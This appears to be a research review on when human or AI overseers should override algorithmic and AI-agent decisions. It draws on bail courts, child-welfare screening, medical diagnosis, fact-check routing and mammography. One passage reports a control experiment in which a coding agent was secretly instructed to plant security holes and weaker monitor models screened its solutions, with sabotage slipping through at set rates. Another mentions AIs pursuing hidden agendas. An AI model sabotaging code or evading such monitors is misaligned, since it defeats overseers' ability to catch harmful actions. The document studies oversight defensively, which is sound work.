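Whether overrides reduce errors depends on how often reviewers correct an algorithm's mistakes and how often they overturn its correct calls. Researchers have studied overrides in courts, on a child-welfare hotline and among doctors. Many of the algorithms in these studies produce simple scores that predict a single outcome, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. These predictions are easier to check than an agent's judgment calls, because later events can show whether a prediction was right.

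### Bail judges and a risk score

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A points-based algorithm estimates this risk from age, criminal record and current charges, then recommends release or detention. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

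A strict judge may see little misconduct because she releases few people, rather than because she predicts well. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them in the same order, scores exactly the same as the algorithm.

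A harder problem is that defendants in jail can't miss court, so nobody observes what they would have done if released. The economists relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that judge released, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group. For a cut-off that releases just over 80% of defendants, the estimate was 13.8%. A judge who releases the same share and sees 16% misconduct has chosen worse than the algorithm would have.

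By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, human discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among those they detained, but changing the 14.7% estimate by one standard error moves that rate by about six points. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the economists extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used upper and lower bounds for everyone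 else. The share was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so a greater concern about serious crime doesn't explain the judges' results.

### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did not override it less often than the others. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which judges beat it, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. To study behaviour, Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the "high-skill" group if there was more than a 10% chance that the judge beat the algorithm. That group is broader than the top 10% and probably includes some judges who did no better than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was still 1.5 points lower for this group than for the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher for the remaining judges.

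Both groups used the information in the algorithm's score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it left out. Each judge had a report with details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer, and usually decided from it before a hearing of less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to the officer's warnings, which did predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

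The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The weaker judges had 3.5 percentage points of extra misconduct by released defendants, and only about 1 point of that came from predictable patterns in how they used the recorded information. Most of the rest seems to come from inconsistency, which is hard to fix by telling judges to ignore particular facts.

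### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Judges there choose between cash bail and release on a signature. The trial randomly determined whether the judge in each case saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have been arrested again if released on a signature, and release on a signature as a false negative if the person was then arrested for a new crime.

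Seeing the recommendation made judges about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but they still departed from it in roughly 30% of cases. Neither false positives nor false negatives changed significantly. A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again. The researchers could measure the change in false positives without knowing what each person given cash bail would have done if released, because randomization gave both groups of cases about the same share of people who would not have been arrested again. If judges who saw the recommendation had released fewer of those people, false positives would have risen by the same amount.

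No one in the trial had bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The score would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, but there was mostly no clear difference in false negatives. Llama 3, an open language model given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judges. The judges were clearly preferable to the score if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed new crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly preferable.

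These results conflict less with the bail study than they seem to. In the Wisconsin comparison, the score's harshness counts against it, while Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. A county could make a harsh score more lenient by raising its cut-off, and the trial doesn't show whether judges would still outperform it then. Similarly, if a refund agent refuses too many requests, supervisors who overturn its refusals will look skilled, but changing the agent's instructions might achieve the same result without their intervention.

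### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Overrides may be more valuable when an algorithm breaks down. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that estimates the risk to the children. Workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk reports, which are flagged "mandatory". The county later found that a technical fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros where the records held real entries. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

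*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the incorrect scores they were shown. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Workers investigated reports that deserved a mandatory flag at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

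The workers had information that the faulty score did not reflect. They had heard or read the caller's account, which was never an input to the model, and they could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where the entries were still correct. They had also learned to assess these records before the score existed. A worker could therefore correct for the fault without noticing it, by reading the file and reaching a different view.

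The workers' decisions changed after the score was introduced, so they did not avoid its errors just by ignoring it. The investigation rate for reports that deserved a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%. The workers seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several, which is close to what overseers should do on the total-evidence view of deference.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the reports that wrongly carried a mandatory flag, compared with 34% of all flagged reports. These figures don't give repair and corruption rates, because even a correct high score doesn't prove that a report needs investigating. Later events offer some support for the workers' choices. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the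 score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. There is no such check on the reports that nobody investigated.

### Better than the human alone, or better than the AI alone

A person can do better with an AI system than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. If a study only compares people with and without the AI, an overseer can't use it to decide whether to keep the person in the process.

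*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI help. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

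Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer.

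Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and most of the tasks were artificial. The better of the two is also a demanding benchmark, because an organisation can choose it only if it knows in advance which one it is. An overseer who hasn't yet measured the agent's accuracy might reasonably prefer a combination that is slightly worse than the better option but much better than the worse one.

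Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better relative to the stronger partner alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.12) than when they didn't (g = −0.17), but the difference was uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, though the true effect could easily have been zero, and explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of 0.31.

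None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, and it fits the bail courts, where judges get poor feedback. They never find out what the people they detained would have done if released, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge.

Newer studies of doctors using large language models have found similar results. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found that doctors' diagnoses were modestly more accurate with a model's help than without it (g = 0.20). That figure doesn't show whether doctors with a model do better than the model alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*,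 looked at studies that also tested the model alone and found that doctors working with a model did not consistently outperform it.

Individual studies show the same gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with an AI that gave either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, physicians did substantially better with a model's help but still did worse than the model alone.

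Doctors often keep their own wrong answers after seeing an AI's advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after seeing the advice in only 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. The advice still helped overall, because these corrections outnumbered the cases in which it misled them.

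In a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, reported in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, physicians' input improved the diagnoses that AI models gave for complex cases. Adding a doctor to a better AI therefore does not always do harm. Medical Economics said in August 2026 that it tends to make outcomes worse, but relied on the 2024 meta-analysis, whose experiments mostly predate the use of language models in medicine.

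### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person can overrule the algorithm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Sometimes they accept bad advice, as when police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. They also reject good advice. For example, American judges sometimes detain people whom a risk score recommends releasing.

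Green's larger concern is that policymakers will assume oversight works. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm, assuming that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when the mistakes get through. The bail study supports part of this argument. The judges had full authority to override the algorithm and more information than it had, but most of them made the results worse. A policy that checked only whether judges were free to disagree would have counted this as successful oversight.

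The evidence that people accept algorithms too readily is weaker, at least for judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found frequent overrides, small effects on decisions and no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In one study they discuss, an algorithm's recommendations influenced sentencing in Virginia less over time. These findings answer the worry that judges rubber-stamp the scores, but they don't show that the overrides were good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

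The Allegheny County study is a stronger reply because reviewers there did protect families from an algorithm's errors. Green acknowledges it but sets it against other research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgments worse. The two bodies of evidence may partly concern different benefits of human review. An average over thousands of bail decisions measures how well people improve on an algorithm that is working normally, but it is weak evidence of how well they guard against one whose inputs have turned to zeros. An organisation could let people stop a malfunctioning system while discouraging them from changing its ordinary decisions.

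Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. This seems a sensible test for AI agents too, although a company might reasonably replace public approval with an internal review. Evidence like the hotline study could help an agency pass, but the results from the bail courts would count against letting every judge override the algorithm without restriction.

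### When overrides have helped

Overrides have helped most clearly when reviewers had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The hotline workers had the caller's account and the correct records. The better bail judges seem to have picked out the useful facts from a report that weaker judges also had, so extra information isn't enough if reviewers can't tell which parts matter.

A reviewer's past results also help show whether to trust their overrides. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after allowing for statistical noise. However, the estimates for individual judges were often too imprecise to rank them reliably. Seniority and how often someone overrides are poor substitutes for past results. The economists also cite research on hiring in which managers who frequently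 overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

A company can compare its supervisors by having them all review the same sample of files with verified answers. Supervisors whose changes reduce errors could keep broad power to override. The others could be limited to reporting faults and new facts until their results improve. Showing them the verified answers after the review would give them the feedback that most experiments left out.

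Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the Wisconsin cases in which judges should follow the score and found them only among defendants with high scores on several risks. Following the score in just those cases would have improved accuracy very little. With a stronger algorithm, people might instead decide only a few kinds of case. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these combinations did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the gain could be due to chance.

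## Choosing which decisions to re-decide and what to show the reviewer

An overseer who can't re-decide everything can send people only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. In confidence routing, the overseer accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and has a person decide the rest afresh. This can improve the results even if the AI is more accurate on average, as long as people are more accurate on the cases they receive.

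### How confidence routing works

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The overseer can run it many times on one case, take the most common answer as the model's decision, and use the share of runs that gave that answer as its confidence. Suppose the shop runs its agent 50 times on the coffee-machine request. The agent pays half in 31 runs, pays in full in 12 and refuses in 7. Its decision is to pay half, with 62% confidence.

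The overseer then sets a threshold using a batch of cases that have verified answers and that both the AI and people have decided. For each possible threshold, the overseer counts how many final answers would be right if the AI decided every case above it and people decided the rest. The overseer picks the threshold that gives the most right answers and tests it on a second batch, because the best score among many thresholds is probably partly due to luck.

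The share of matching runs measures consistency, and a consistent model can still be wrong. An agent that misreads the 30-day rule the same way every time will score 100% confidence. On judgment calls, confidence can also be low when no run was wrong, for example if the agent splits evenly between paying half and paying in full and the shop would accept either. A shop that cares more about whether to pay than how much could count all payments as one answer and refusals as another.

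### A test on 1,918 fact-checks

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, which skilled raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Separately, 475 online workers checked the sentences without AI help, typically five or six per sentence.

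The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the human raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues gave people the final say wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. The whole gain came from 280 sentences. The middle column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Who decided | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
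|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Routed | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |
| Routed, with people shown the AI's evidence | 84.5% | about 92% | 91.3% |

People got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did, and 30 out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on these sentences than on the others, while people's was only 11 points lower.

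Routing worked because the 280 routed sentences, 15% of the total, contained almost half of the AI's mistakes. The break-even formula implies that review of these sentences helps if the corruption rate is below about two-thirds of the repair rate. For the other 1,638 sentences, the corruption rate must be below about a twelfth of the repair rate.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the results, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high. The basic finding doesn't depend on using exactly 62%, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

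Routing by confidence doesn't catch the mistakes an AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person would have checked. In the best version, which was 91.3% accurate, these mistakes make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. An overseer who routes by confidence should also have people check a random sample of the confident answers, or these errors will stay hidden.

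### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The AI had already searched the web and reasoned about each of the 280 sentences, so Jain and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they saw some of that work. They ran ten experiments, each with a different group of about 70 people. One group had no help, and the others saw combinations of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

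Only the combination of search results and quotations selected by the AI significantly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the formula for review errors, the evidence cut the corruption rate from 28.7% to 20.7% and left the repair rate about the same.

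Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when the reviewer would have done better alone. People who saw both were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, the best result of any group, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. Showing arguments for both sides, as in a debate, neither misled people nor helped them.

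Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning is especially risky after routing, because the AI is often wrong on the cases they receive. A display that improves reviewers' decisions on average across all cases can therefore make their decisions worse on the routed ones.

Jain and colleagues got the 91.3% figure by collecting more ratings from people who saw the evidence and taking a majority vote on each sentence. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. A shop with one supervisor per file would gain less. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

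A later round of experiments makes practice a plausible explanation. By then, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing with unaided raters reached 90.3%, still better than the AI or people alone, but showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help. An overseer who finds a display that works for new reviewers should test it again once those reviewers have experience.

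### When confidence doesn't identify the right cases

Routing achieved much less in a broader study that Rishub Jain also led. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. Each question was answered 20 times by GPT-5-mini and once each by three to five online workers. The researchers dropped one group of questions that the AI nearly always got right, chose their thresholds using 40% of the rest and tested them on the remaining 952.

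The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the human majority was right on 49.9%. The best routing methods reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

Human review could improve accuracy little, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even perfect routing could have raised accuracy only to about 78%. Confidence didn't help identify the questions where people could help, because it was similar for the AI's right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues used the model's stated confidence, calibrated against known answers, because it predicted accuracy better than the share of runs that gave the same answer. On the deception questions, none of the confidence measures they tried did better than chance.

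Low confidence mostly picked out questions that were hard for everyone. On 122 test questions where the AI's confidence was among its lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time, but unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time. Sending those questions to people would have added errors. Before routing low-confidence cases to reviewers, an overseer should check that the reviewers are more accurate than the AI on those cases, not just that the AI does badly on them.

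The people in this study were not experts, and specialists might have added more on the science questions. People and the AI also seemed to notice different things. In conversations where an AI might be pursuing a hidden agenda, people were better at spotting manipulation and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. An overseer could use such differences to choose who decides each type of case. If supervisors have proved better than the agent at judging requests that include a hardship story, the shop might send all such requests to a supervisor, however confident the agent is.

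### How routing affects the reviewers

Routing changes the mix of cases that people see, which can make people less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that several routing methods send people a disproportionate share of the kinds of cases that were rare in the AI's training data. In a set of chest X-rays where one class made up about 3% of the training images, the methods sent people 38% to 48% of that class when set to refer only about 10% of all images.

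The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures showed smooth galaxies, but only 62% when 90% did. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. Participants may have begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, but the evidence for this is only exploratory.

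A refund supervisor who has approved fifteen routed requests in a row could make the same mistake and refuse the sixteenth because a refusal seems overdue. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

### Routing in Swedish breast screening

A Swedish trial used an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The screening programme normally uses two. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

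This score estimates the risk of cancer, unlike the confidence measure in the fact-checking study, so the second reader reviews the scans of the women most likely to have it. An earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cites studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score.

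*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

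The trial's main purpose was to compare rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement of showing that AI support didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

The trial is strong evidence for this way of using AI, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score for every examination and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. They also had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Routing explains the saved readings, but the scores and marks probably explain many of the extra cancers found, since most examinations had fewer human readers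 than usual.

One hospital unit read all the mammograms in the Swedish trial, using one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so other clinics might get different results. A radiologist still read nearly every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe to leave low-risk cases to the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as standard reading (a ratio of 0.98).

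A clinic would also need to recheck its threshold whenever it updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of a mammography system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. So the same threshold could send a different set of women to a second reader after an update.

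### Adjusting a threshold to meet a target failure rate

An overseer can also let the threshold adjust itself as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method for AI agents that starts from a failure rate the overseer is willing to accept. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or referring the case to a human. Other AI models or simple checks, which the method calls overseers, then score every action too. An action gets a larger penalty the more its scores differ from the fallback's scores. The agent takes the action with the highest value of:

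usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. When it is zero, the agent ignores the overseers, and when it is high enough, the agent always chooses the fallback. After each action, the system updates it:

new λ = λ + η(failure − target)

Here "failure" is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, and η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so λ stays level only when one action in 20 fails.

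Overman and Bayati prove that the failure rate can't stay above the target in the long run, even if the cases change or someone picks them to cause trouble. After n actions, it can exceed the target by at most:

(1 + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η)/n

λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is the value at which the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ starts at 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the excess is at most 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 points after 1,000.

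The method was tested on 300 software problems. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it was secretly instructed to add a security hole to the most thorough one. The quickest solution was never sabotaged and served as the fallback. Ten weaker AI models scored each solution after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. With a 5% target, the system chose a sabotaged solution 5.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% when the agent always used its most thorough solution.

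With this level of safety, the system solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when it always chose the fallback. A 25% failure target raised the share solved to 19.7%, but sabotaged solutions got through 21.0% of the time. In a shop handling refunds, where the fallback would be to send the request to a supervisor, a lower failure target would mean more referrals.

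The shop would need to remember that the error target covers all requests, including those referred to the supervisor. The method assumes the supervisor is always right, so it counts every referral as a success even if the supervisor makes a mistake. If the shop sets a 5% target and the agent refers 600 of 1,000 requests, the agent can get 50 of the other 400 wrong, an error rate of 12.5%, and still meet the target.

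The method also depends on finding out which actions failed. Overman and Bayati show that it can cope with delays and random errors in these reports. But if the shop relied on complaints, the agent would become less cautious than it should be, so the shop should base the adjustments on checks of a random sample of decisions. Even then, the method controls an average over many actions, and Overman and Bayati warn that it is poorly suited to rare disasters.

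### Whether reviewers should answer first

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may find it hard to form their own. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

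Jain and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they must answer before seeing it. The Swedish trial partly followed this approach, since radiologists read each examination before they saw the AI's marks but knew its risk score from the start. Routing gives reviewers a similar hint, because those who receive only uncertain cases know that the AI was unsure.

When the supervisor should see the agent's answer depends on the standard of review. In full re-decision, the supervisor doesn't need to see it. In clear-error review, the supervisor has to see it eventually, but can first read the file and record an answer and a level of confidence. This provides the independent opinion that the log-odds rule requires. It also takes as much time per file as full re-decision, so a busy office might do it only for routed files and a random sample of the others.

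### What to withhold from the reviewer

The fact-checking results suggest showing new reviewers the evidence but hiding the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, at least until they have answered. In the coffee machine case, the supervisor would see the delivery date, the relevant sentence of the policy and the hospital letter, but not the half refund or the agent's reasons for it. This is a reasonable starting point for judgment calls, but the fact-checks had right answers, and nobody has shown that the same display works best when several answers are acceptable.

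Evidence can mislead too, because the agent chooses what to include. Jain and colleagues made sure every quotation matched its source word for word, and warned people that the selection might still be incomplete or irrelevant. The shop should do the same and link to the full file, so the supervisor can look for anything the agent left out.

Breaking a case into smaller questions can also hide what matters. Xu and colleagues had the AI divide each question into parts and send people the parts it was unsure about. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't help detect deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI asked people about the gardening advice and never asked whether the other AI was being deceptive.

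### Measuring over-reliance

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by taking only the cases the AI got wrong and comparing people who saw its output with people who had no help. An overseer can do the same with a sample of verified files, choosing at random which reviewers see the AI's output.

Suppose, with invented figures, that supervisors working alone are right on 65% of the files the agent got wrong and 80% of those it got right. Seeing the agent's verdict lowers the first figure to 45% and raises the second to 92.5%. If the agent is wrong on 40 of 200 files, supervisors get 154 right alone and 166 right with the verdict, so showing the verdict appears to help. If the agent is wrong on 100 of 200 routed files, they get 145 right alone but only about 138 with the verdict. The shop should therefore run the test on the kind of files that supervisors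 will receive.

It should also check how often supervisors remain wrong when the agent is right, which Jain and colleagues call under-reliance. A supervisor who ignores the agent completely would never over-rely on it but would gain nothing from its work.

If supervisors record an answer before they see the agent's, the shop can also measure how they change their minds. Jain and colleagues point to two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. A low score on the second measure means supervisors are giving up right answers, which the shop might prevent by hiding the verdict. If supervisors often start with the wrong answer, they probably need better evidence or more training.

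## Limiting the grounds on which an AI reviewer may overrule

An AI reviewer can read every file cheaply, so an overseer who uses one may not need to choose which decisions to review. But the reviewer could then wrongly overturn any correct decision. The overseer can limit these errors by listing the grounds on which the reviewer may overrule the agent and having ordinary software confirm that the reviewer has proved one of them before any change takes effect.

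### The same reviews under two rules

Ali tested this idea by applying two rules to the same set of reviews. In each task, an AI agent is given seven options and must propose the best one that satisfies a fixed constraint. A second AI model reads the task and the proposal, then records on a form whether the proposal breaks the constraint, which option the reviewer recommends, and the relevant figures for both options.

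Under broad authority, the AI reviewer's recommendation becomes the final decision as long as software can read the form. Under the "evidence gate", it takes effect only if the form correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and names a replacement that satisfies it. Software checks the form's figures against the task data. Both rules use the same reviews, so any difference in results comes from how much authority the reviewer has.

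In the first 96 tasks, the options are policies, and each of seven simulated people has a preferred one. A policy is permitted only if it is close enough to the wishes of one protected person, and the best permitted policy is the one closest to everyone's wishes overall. In another 96 tasks, the options are portfolios of public projects. A portfolio must stay within a budget and give a protected group a minimum level of coverage, and the best one offers the greatest public benefit.

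Ali planted three kinds of proposal in every task. A correct proposal is the best permitted option. A violating proposal breaks the constraint. A compliant but suboptimal proposal satisfies the constraint but is worse than another permitted option. In the refund shop, refunding a gift card would be a violation, while refunding half the price of the coffee machine would be compliant, even if a full refund would have been better.

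Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, did the reviewing. The counts below are out of 96 proposals of each kind.

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled under broad authority | Violations corrected to the best option only under broad authority | Compliant proposals raised to the best option under broad authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
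| Portfolios, Qwen | 57 | 2 | 49 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

Because the gate allows changes only to violating proposals, the reviewers could not spoil correct proposals or improve compliant ones. The experiment measures how much this restriction matters with real reviewers. The gate lost almost none of the repairs, but for Mistral on the portfolio tasks it lost 84 improvements out of 96, or 87.5 percentage points.

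With broad authority, Mistral's final choices broke the constraint in only 3 of 288 policy reviews, so nearly all of its 85 harmful changes replaced the best permitted policy with a worse permitted one. Overseers should worry about this kind of change on judgment calls, where the reviewer can always find another permissible answer to prefer.

Ali also estimated how good the agent has to be before the gate becomes the better rule. If a portfolio satisfies the constraint, the gate leads to the best choice more often than broad authority when the agent has already found that choice more than a threshold percentage of the time. The threshold is 46% with Qwen as reviewer and 68% with Mistral. On the policy tasks, it is 2% with Qwen and 7% with Mistral.

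When the models wrote their own policy proposals, Qwen found the best option in only 8 of 96 tasks and Mistral in 4. This should have favoured broad authority, since there were few right proposals to spoil and many wrong ones to correct. But Qwen's reviews corrected 2 proposals and spoiled 7 of the 8 that were right, while Mistral's corrected 6 and spoiled all 4. With the gate, Qwen corrected one proposal and spoiled none. The gate didn't change how often Mistral ended with the best option.

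### Telling the reviewer it can leave a decision alone

Reviewers were always asked for a recommendation on the form, which may have encouraged them to change proposals. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate the proposal. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, while Mistral replaced all 48.

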